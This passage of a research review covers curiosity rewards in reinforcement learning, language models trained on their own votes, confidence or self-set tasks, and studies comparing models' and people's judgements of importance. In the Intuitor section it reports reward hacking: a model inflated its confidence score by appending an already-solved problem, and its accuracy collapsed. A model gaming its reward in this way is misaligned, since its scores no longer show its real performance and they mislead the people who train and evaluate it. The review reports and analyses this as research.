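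Burda and colleagues suggest that this match comes from game design. Designers guide players through a sequence of new challenges, and dying returns players to familiar scenes. If so, the curious agents benefited from human judgements about what should come next, even without being given the score. In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play, either because novelty was less closely related to points or because the agents explored poorly.

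Random network distillation had similar success with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare and hard to reach. Without using the score, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They earned some points because they needed keys to open doors. But they had no reason to repeat an action that earned points once it had become familiar, so their scores were not consistently high. When the researchers added the game score to the reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally completed the level.

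The large-scale study also tested the noisy-television problem by putting a television in a nine-room maze. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television whose channel the agent could change drastically slowed the curiosity-rewarded agents' learning, although some still learned to reach the goal after much longer training.

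### Recent tests in games and simulated robots

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested a form of learning progress as a reward. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns to predict the error that the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the first network's current error. For television static, the current error stays large and the second network learns to predict a similarly large one, so the reward tends towards zero.

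In one test, the agent drove a simulated car up a hill, and the team measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed it visited. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of combinations that agents visited under four of the rewards.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
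|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with the action-based encoder | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |

The action-based encoder can use the random numbers on the screen to detect that the agent took the extra action, so training favors keeping them, even though the encoder should ignore noise unrelated to the agent's actions. The learning-progress reward lost the least performance when noise was added, but it was not the best reward without noise. Its advantage over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because the test used only five runs and the results varied widely.

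The pattern was similar in a simulated maze with 2,176 positions. When a wall showed flickering pixels, agents rewarded for learning progress visited 1,434 positions, more than agents given any other reward tested. They also visited the most positions, 1,340, when standing still triggered random photographs. Without noise, agents rewarded for reaching states far from those in memory did slightly better than those rewarded for learning progress.

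*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) points out that measures of learning progress mostly describe learning that has already happened. An agent, however, has to decide where to direct its effort before it knows how much it will learn there.

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward agents for reaching situations whose futures are hard to predict. Their network learns to match a state and action with states that came later in the same run, and to separate them from states in other runs. Static that follows the same distribution at every moment doesn't help with this matching, so the representation can ignore it. The paper reports better coverage than earlier methods in mazes for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, a simulated robot-arm task, and the survival game Craftax-Classic. Adding a noisy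 television did not reduce performance.

Curiosity is not always sufficient or necessary. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) finds that rewarding frames that look different from those already seen is not enough to complete its games, and instead uses curiosity to search for interesting stretches of play. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports that a method without a curiosity reward was competitive with random network distillation in the full version of Craftax, where agents do receive a score.

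Even an agent that maximises its intrinsic reward perfectly can miss useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent can inspect it to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently switches off a display. If the agent keeps the display instead, it can press buttons and see digits and random colours. It already knows the rule behind the display, so this teaches it nothing new about the machine.

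Viteri and colleagues prove that agents that maximise prediction error skip the inspection, because the colours remain unpredictable. Agents that maximise empowerment also skip it, because the buttons let them control the digits. Agents that maximise a particular reward for rarely seen observations skip it too if they plan far enough ahead. Agents that maximise total information gain avoid this problem when the number of possible worlds is finite and later gains count as much as early ones.

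### Curiosity in language-model agents

A language-model agent can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough for curiosity. Generating more varied answers changes which actions the agent tries, but it doesn't improve the agent's predictions about its environment. In their view, a curious agent must predict how the environment will respond, learn from the result, choose actions because they are likely to teach it something, and retain what it learned after the text is no longer in its input. In open-ended work, it must also choose what to investigate.

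This definition comes from the research tradition that co-author Schmidhuber helped start, and other researchers use "curiosity" more loosely. The distinction is still useful because some methods called "curiosity" reward something else. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a 2025 training method, gives a language model a bonus for responses to which the model itself assigns a low probability, which encourages variety without testing any prediction about the world.

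Amayuelas and colleagues consider WorldLLM much closer to their standard. The system writes hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds, revises them based on what happens, and chooses actions using an intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked best as the reward in its experiments. Learning progress, a more complex reward that handles noise well in theory, did worse because it was hard to estimate.

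Another system, AutoDiscovery, compares how likely a language model rates a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards large changes. It selects questions without a stated research goal, but people supply the datasets and the rule that a large change in the rating is worth pursuing. In WorldLLM, people specify the environment that the hypotheses describe. Neither system meets the standard for choosing its own objective.

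Measuring learning progress usually requires retraining a model after each observation, which takes a lot of computation. Elmoznino and colleagues studied whether a model that learns from examples in its input, without changing its weights, could provide a measure that takes less. One candidate reward was how much an observation improves predictions of later ones. This reward can be high even when an observation teaches nothing about how objects move. For example, seeing a ball on the left helps predict that it will be on the left a moment later.

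They prove that, in general, no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions can avoid errors like this in environments where one state affects the next. The approach works better when each action is a separate experiment whose result doesn't depend on the current state, and the estimate then approaches the true information gain as the sequence of experiments gets longer.

Agents can also discover something useful and fail to act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in environments that contained complete solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, the agents saw documentation in over 90% of attempts for a command that returns the complete solution,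 but used the command in fewer than 7%. An agent may avoid such a command because it looks like cheating, so low use doesn't prove that the agent failed to recognise the command's relevance.

### The dark-room objection

The free-energy principle, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the opposite idea to curiosity, that organisms act to keep their long-term surprise low. A sensation with probability *p* has a surprise of −ln *p*. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* describes how an organism can avoid surprises by looking for what it expects.

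Critics object that an animal whose goal is to reduce surprise should go into a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing is easier to predict. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, concludes that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise. Agents rewarded for prediction error or learning progress do not have this problem, because they earn nothing in a fully predictable room.

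Defenders reply that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how predictable sensations are in themselves from how surprising they are to a particular organism. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.01 to spending the day in a dark room. The surprise of doing so is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. For a bat whose model gives it a probability of 0.9, the surprise is only about 0.1 nats. To minimise surprise, the person would leave the room and the bat would stay, so in this theory a high prior probability acts as a preference.

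The reply answers the objection by putting the preference for light or darkness into the model. For living things, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes such prior beliefs, including an aversion to dehydration, to natural selection and learning. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history of its own, so its designers have to write the preferences or build a process that produces them.

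*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise finds that what counts as minimal free energy depends on the modeller's assumptions about the agent and its task. For example, a modeller can reasonably assume no preference for either direction in a laboratory test of whether dots are moving left or right, but an animal looking for food needs preferences among outcomes.

Some defenders have also suggested that agents leave the dark room because they optimistically expect something better outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent whose model favours dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in seeking one out. The principle of minimising surprise doesn't provide a way to judge which agent has better preferences.

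### New and learnable, but trivial

Rewarding learning progress avoids the problems of the coin and the dark room, but the reward does not measure whether a pattern matters. Suppose the imagined hospital system controls a camera. It can study the corridor floor, whose tiles follow an elaborate design, or a patient whose breathing is slowly changing. If learning the tile design would reduce its prediction error by 500 bits and learning the breathing pattern would reduce it by 50, the system would earn more reward by studying the floor.

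*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) interprets interestingness as learnability, using the example of a research student who ignores a paper's font but studies its new method. But if a laboratory changed its fonts according to a complicated rule, every paper could teach the student something new about fonts. The student would still have good reason to study the method, because it helps with questions the student cares about. *OMNI* (2023) therefore treats "learnable" and "interesting" as separate requirements, and gives a language model human examples of what counts as interesting.

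## Training signals and objectives that models produce themselves

Curiosity rewards guide what an agent explores. In 2025, several research groups tried using self-produced signals to train language models to reason, in place of the usual answer keys.

In the usual procedure, a model attempts problems with known answers, and a verifier rewards each attempt that gets the right one. A widely used training algorithm, GRPO, collects several attempts at the same problem and computes an advantage for each,

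*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *σ*

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO accepts any number as a reward, so researchers can replace the verifier's score with something the model computes.

### Agreement among a model's answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the answer key with a vote. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common one, *y*\*, serves as the correct answer. The reward is

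*r*ᵢ = 1 if *y*ᵢ = *y*\*, and 0 otherwise

GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers, and the changed model casts the next round of votes.

Suppose there are only eight answers, five "12" and three "15". The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each "12" has an advantage of 0.77 and each "15" an advantage of −1.29. These advantages are the same whichever answer is right, so if 15 is right, training reinforces the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round in this way, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool before counting them.

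A wrong vote does less damage when the model's mistakes are scattered. If all eight answers are wrong, and two are "12" while the other six all differ, "12" wins the vote. Those two answers wrongly earn a reward, but the other six correctly get zero. Zuo and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At the start, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The second figure overstates how useful the rewards are. If 95% of a model's answers are wrong, a rule that gives every answer zero is 95% accurate, but it produces no advantages, so the model learns nothing.

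After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four tests. However, its accuracy fell 1.4 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In another run, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its own initial majority-vote answers, so training had done more than teach the model to repeat those answers.

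People still supplied the questions, which came from the tests without their answers. Each question also needed a short answer that a program could compare with other answers, and the starting model needed relevant knowledge. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smaller model gained 45.4 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 16.8 on the hardest.

### Confidence

A vote requires answers that match exactly, but a model's confidence is available for any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used it as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. They measured confidence by self-certainty, the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution:

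*r* = −(1/*TV*) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(*V* *p*ₜⱼ)

where *T* is the number of tokens in the response, *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *p*ₜⱼ is the probability of token *j* at step *t*.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give a self-certainty of zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The score is the same whichever token has the high probability, so it doesn't depend on whether that token is right. The method relies on models tending to be more confident when they are correct.

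In each update, the model wrote seven responses to each of 128 problems, and GRPO made the more confident ones more likely. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's percentage scores after training on the same mathematics problems with each of three rewards. The last two columns are tests of programming, which was not part of the training.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
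| None (before training) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results than training on the answer key in mathematics, but clearly better results in programming. Zhao, Kang and colleagues suggest that self-certainty encourages the model to explain its reasoning in more detail, since it scores every token and not just the final answer.

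The team removed the answers from the training set, but people had still written and chosen the problems. All 7,500 came from MATH, a curated collection of competition mathematics, so its compilers had already decided what was worth practising. The team also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

The results also depended on which version of the model computed the confidence scores. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the responses, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to inflate its score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen during the experiment when the model in training scored its own responses.

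### Tasks that models set themselves

In both methods above, people choose the problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) a single model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. To solve a task, the model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

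The training loop begins with the model proposing, for instance, a program and an input. Python, an ordinary programming language, runs the program to obtain the true output and rejects tasks that cause errors. The model then attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt. A correct solution earns the solver 1, and the proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate *s*:

*r* = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

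The proposer therefore gets no reward for a task that is impossible or that the solver always gets right. The system also runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, to remove programs that behave randomly. It separately penalizes badly formatted responses.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dispensed with the outside check. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained the copies in turn. The Solver learns from majority votes, as in TTRL. The Challenger's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it, is

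*r* = 1 − 2|*q* − ½|

where *q* is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with its most common one. R-Zero also penalises repeated questions. With eight attempts at each task, the two rewards favour different levels of difficulty:

| Attempts that are right (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
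| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours tasks that the solver rarely completes, while R-Zero favours questions on which the Solver's answers split evenly. R-Zero can give its highest reward to a badly worded question if the Solver's responses are divided between two guesses, because a vote among those responses does not establish whether the question has an answer.

Both methods improved their models. Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had learned from 57,000 problems that people had collected. But the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also applied Absolute Zero to that version,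 and the gains they report imply a combined average of about 46.8%, below the earlier model's 48.6%. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning.

"Zero data" in the titles refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text. For Absolute Zero, researchers also supplied the Python executor, the three types of task, the instructions for proposing tasks and one trivial program as a first example. The researchers chose programming partly because a computer can check the answers. The system then selects which programs to practise on, but its reward measures a program's difficulty, not its usefulness. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop to train models to search for information, with a search environment in place of Python.

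### AlphaZero and the winning condition

Zhao, Wu and colleagues liken Absolute Zero to AlphaZero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero is the clearest case of learning without human examples, because its network started with random weights and never saw a human game.

For each position, the network produced a probability *p*ₐ for every move *a* and a forecast *v* of the result. A search through possible continuations turned these into better move probabilities, *π*ₐ. Apart from a penalty on large weights, training minimised

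(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ *π*ₐ ln *p*ₐ

where *z* was 1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term improves the forecast, and the second teaches the network to choose the moves that the search preferred.

AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, without human examples, that a queen matters more than a pawn. But people supplied the rules and the winning condition, and such rankings depend on both. In losing chess, players must capture when they can, and a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. A system trained the same way on that game would learn when to give its queen away. AlphaZero shows how much a system can learn about relevance without human data once people have set its objective.

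### Random and wrong rewards

Higher accuracy after a model trains on its own votes or confidence does not necessarily mean that the signal picked out good answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several kinds of reward, including some that should have taught it little or nothing. They report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct answers, 27.1 with majority votes, 24.1 with deliberately wrong answers, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 with rewards for the answer's format alone.

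*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, since good and bad answers are equally likely to have a positive advantage. With clipping, once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, GRPO stops pushing it further in that direction. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can reach its lower limit of 0.72 but not its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the token's probability but no increases. Repeated random updates can then strengthen the model's existing tendencies. In this model, one such tendency was to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help with mathematics.

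Other researchers explain the result differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The model had evidently seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore argues that the training activates memorised answers. A third group finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains in other models. The studies used different prompts and settings, and the review leaves the question open.

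Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format, and that the original experiments omitted the model's standard instruction to put the final answer in a box. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the original study, with official or standardised results. They argue that understated starting scores inflate the reported gains.

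The instruction a person puts in the prompt can influence what a model learns even when neither the question nor the reward contains any information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

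For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, majority voting was only 5.7 points better than random rewards, so most of the gain may have little to do with the model's ability to recognise good answers. Voting does seem to add information in other models. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Zuo and colleagues, however, found that majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Zhao, Kang and colleagues report that random rewards led to collapse in their set-up, while self-certainty gave stable improvements. A convincing test of a self-produced signal therefore needs a random control, several model families, and problems written after the models were trained.

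*No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards based on internal signals helped base models early in training, sometimes as much as rewards based on an answer key, but did little for models that had already learned to follow instructions. This suggests that part of the early gain comes from learning to present answers properly. That does not explain all the gains, because Zuo and colleagues also report sizeable gains from voting in instruction-tuned models, which they trained directly on the test questions.

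### How long the gains last

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers at first worked about as well as rewarding it for matching an answer key, but that models later learned to give consistent answers at the expense of correct ones. It suggests stopping training early or starting with easier problems. However, deciding when to stop usually requires a set of problems labeled with correct answers.

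He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied this decline in detail. Their explanation starts from the probability *p* that the model gives the majority answer. If training fully optimised the voting reward in one round, the new probability would be

*p*′ = *p* e^(1/*β*) / (*p* e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*)

where *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the model as it was before the round. In the example of eight answers, *p* starts at about 0.625. With *β* = 1, three rounds would raise it to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that *p* approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update increases its probability. Whether that answer is correct does not enter the calculation.

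They checked this on 25 problems, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one for 100 rounds with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

The team then trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five different rewards, and every reward eventually made it worse:

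- **Majority voting and self-certainty** declined most slowly.
- **The probability of the whole response** favoured very short answers, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below 1.
- **Two measures of low entropy** favoured repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

Careful tuning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the most stable settings, collapse came after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

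In runs of 600 updates with majority voting, the model remained stable when it trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This may explain why TTRL worked so well on small tests. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model's behaviour only locally, while a large one shifts it everywhere. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports the idea that collapse spreads between problems. In its experiments, removing a direction of change that the problems had in common prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

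In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model give the wrong answers consistently, yet its scores on two other mathematics tests improved. They conclude that greater confidence can help on problems where the model already tends towards the right answer. As with random rewards, the improvement did not require the training signal to identify good answers.

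The starting model also affects how long training stays useful. A Llama base model failed within 40 updates and a Qwen base model within 200, while a Qwen variant that had already been trained further remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. propose the time to collapse as a quick test of a model and say that it needs no labels. But they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the self-produced rewards match the true ones, which is hard to check without labels.

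Models that write their own questions also run into trouble when those questions become too similar in substance. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, because questions that look different come to exercise the same skills. A version that counters this kept improving for five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the questions stop varying in substance early in training, and that common measures based on wording don't detect this.

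Several remedies bring in information beyond the model's current answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its labels from answers to rephrased questions or from a separate version of the model, which makes training more stable. He et al. see more promise in tasks where checking is easier than solving. They trained models on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, and had the models check their own solutions. The accuracy of these checks fell at first and then recovered, while the number of correct solutions kept rising. Arithmetic determines whether a solution is correct, but people chose the puzzle and the target.

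### Learning the learning rule

In all these methods, people write the formula for the reward and the algorithm that learns from it. But a system can also learn part of the algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) presented a method that learns both what an agent should predict and how it should use its predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea on a much larger scale.

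The agents choose actions and also make predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. A second network, called the meta-network, takes an agent's recent experience as input and computes targets for its actions and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its actions and predictions closer to those targets. Training determines how the meta-network computes the targets, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning researchers write the formula, for example that a prediction should equal the total reward still to come.

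The outer objective is the reward that the agents collect in their environments. If *φ* stands for the weights of the meta-network, the method looks for

*φ*\* = the *φ* that maximises E[*J*(*θ*_φ)]

where *θ*_φ are the weights of an agent trained with that rule, *J* is the total reward it goes on to earn, with later rewards counting for less, and the average runs over many agents and environments. The method improves *φ* by differentiating through the agents' updates, as *DataRater* does to learn the value of documents.

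Suppose one version of the rule trains agents to predict how bright the screen will be, and another trains them to predict when a large reward is coming. If agents trained with the first version later score 20 points and those trained with the second score 60, the second version ranks higher under the outer objective. If the game gave points for bright screens instead, the first could rank higher. The real method uses the score to guide many small adjustments to the rule, rather than to choose between two finished versions.

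Oh and colleagues derived their rule from the experience of a population of agents in many complex environments, and it outperformed all existing rules on Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that this rule, Disco57, scored 13.86. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. The rule also worked on benchmarks not used in its discovery, including the dungeon game NetHack, which is stronger evidence of generality than the Atari result. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and performed better.

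The learned predictions anticipated events that matter for play, such as large rewards and moments when the agent would be uncertain which action to take. Nobody had specified these events in advance. The rule learned which upcoming events were relevant to earning points, although the games' designers had decided what earned points.

### Rewards shaped by evolution

Singh, Lewis and Barto gave an account of this arrangement in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished the reward that an agent learns from, *r*, from the fitness *F* by which an outside process judges its whole life. The optimal reward is

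*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

where *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r*, and the average runs over the environments it might face. In animals, evolution performs the search. An animal learns from pleasure and pain, and natural selection favours animals whose pleasures and pains lead to more offspring.

The best reward can differ from the fitness measure. In one of their simulations, an agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its fitness was the number of moments it spent without hunger. Thirst did not count towards fitness. Yet the best reward they found also favoured not being thirsty, because an agent with a short life and limited ability to learn did better when drinking was rewarding in itself. Someone who observed only the agent would think water was one of its goals, but the outer search had made water rewarding only because drinking helped the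 agent to eat.

Oh and colleagues learned a rule for updating an agent, whereas Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for a reward, but in both cases an outer measure determines what the agent learns from. A learned objective can therefore be new and surprising even if the system did not choose its own purpose. Singh, Lewis and Barto chose to count the moments when their simulated agent was not hungry, whereas nobody chose reproduction as the measure in nature, which is why evolution also appears in replies to the argument that only living things can determine relevance.

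## How models' judgements of importance compare with people's

Researchers have compared language models' judgements of importance with people's in summaries, web searches and choices of research question. Close agreement would make a model useful, but it would not show that the model had determined importance independently, because a model can learn some of people's priorities by being trained to predict their writing.

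### What models keep in a short summary

Someone who has to cut a report from 200 words to ten reveals what they consider essential. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) applied this idea to 13 models by having them summarise texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The researchers chose kinds of text that have few ready-made summaries in training data: 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

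To compare the summaries, the team had a language model write questions that texts of each kind usually answer, such as which condition a trial treated. Merging duplicates left between 10 and 21 questions per collection. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims. The score of question *t* in summary *s* is

*f*(*t*, *s*) = claims in the answer that *s* supports / all claims in the answer

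If a 200-word summary supports five of an answer's six claims and a 20-word summary supports only two, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.33. The more salient a question is to a model, the less its score falls as the summaries get shorter.

In the trial abstracts, the focus of the study and the condition being treated scored well even in ten-word summaries. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often the abstracts reported a topic did not alone determine its priority in the summaries. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently included them.

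Each model ranked the questions in nearly the same order every time. The correlation between repeated runs averaged 0.98, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. However, a baseline that selected material at random reached 0.92, probably because averaging over 90 or more texts evens out the differences between individual summaries. On a stricter test, the models were also fairly consistent in which individual claims they included, with agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Models from the same family did not reliably agree more with each other than with models from other families.

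The team also asked the models to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5. These ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the same models kept in their summaries. Eighteen experts, including three doctors for the clinical trials, rated the same questions. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' summaries and 0.32 with the models' ratings.

| Texts | Experts with one another | GPT-4o's ratings with experts | Models' summaries with experts | Random selection with experts |
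|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The experts' disagreement limits how closely any model's ratings can match theirs. Suppose each expert's ratings combine a shared view with independent noise, and two experts correlate at *r*. A rater whose ratings matched the shared view exactly would correlate with each expert at √*r*, which is 0.77 for the meetings and 0.40 for astrophysics. By this standard, the ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were close to the best possible. In all four collections, they also matched the experts better than the experts matched one another.

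In two of the four collections, the summaries matched the experts' judgements no better than random selection did, and disagreement among the experts does not explain this. Several models scored above the average on the meetings, reaching 0.5 or more. Trienes and colleagues used the 200-word summaries for the comparison because that length gave the best match, so the choice of length does not explain the low figures either.

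Some of the mismatch may depend on who the summary is for. All three doctors gave a trial's significant statistical results the top rating of 5, while the summaries' score, converted to the same scale, was 2.5. The doctors rated a trial's implications and recommendations at 2.0, partly because they preferred to draw their own conclusions, while the summaries' score was 4.6. A patient might reasonably prefer the models' summaries. Trienes and colleagues do not treat the ratings as a gold standard, because what experts call important may differ from what they would put in a summary.

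### Newer models and readers' highlights

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) tested two newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against passages that people had highlighted for their own use. Both researchers work for Glasp, which makes highlighting software. They used 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 readers, and looked at the sentences that readers had marked most often. Each model ranked a document's sentences by importance and kept the top 20%.

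Readers tend to highlight long sentences and sentences near the beginning of a document, so a program that simply keeps the opening lines can appear to match their choices. To control for this, the researchers compared each highlighted sentence with unmarked sentences of similar length and position in the same document. For example, if the model keeps a highlighted sentence and one of its two matches, that sentence adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the score. Keeping only the opening lines scored 0.003.

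| Method | Advantage of highlighted sentences |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.196 |
| One human reader | 0.182 |
| Shared vocabulary with the rest of the document | 0.098 |
| Word-frequency method from 1958 | 0.088 |

GPT-5.4 predicted the other readers' highlights about as well as a single reader did. But counting words recovered roughly half of the effect, so much of what readers highlight can be predicted from a document's vocabulary. The researchers had to discard 38% of the highlighted sentences because they had no suitable match, and rewording the prompt changed the result by a factor of two.

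Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their finding seems to contradict the weak match in the earlier study, and they don't resolve the conflict. One study used human ratings of general questions, while the other used human highlights in particular documents. The tasks also differed. Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked for an explicit ranking, and GPT-4o's explicit ratings had matched the experts much better than its summaries did (0.53 against 0.25 on average). Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from the difference between rating information and summarising it.

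Neither people's explicit ratings of importance nor their choices of what to summarise or highlight are an agreed standard. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) notes that explicit ratings differ because people have different prior knowledge and different ideas of importance, and describes an alternative that defines salience by what goes into summaries. *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026) uses five summaries of each text to build a graded measure on that definition, but states that it assumes, without proving, that this is the right target. Nakayashiki and Watanabe claim only that highlights record what readers chose to keep.

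### Relevance judgements for search engines

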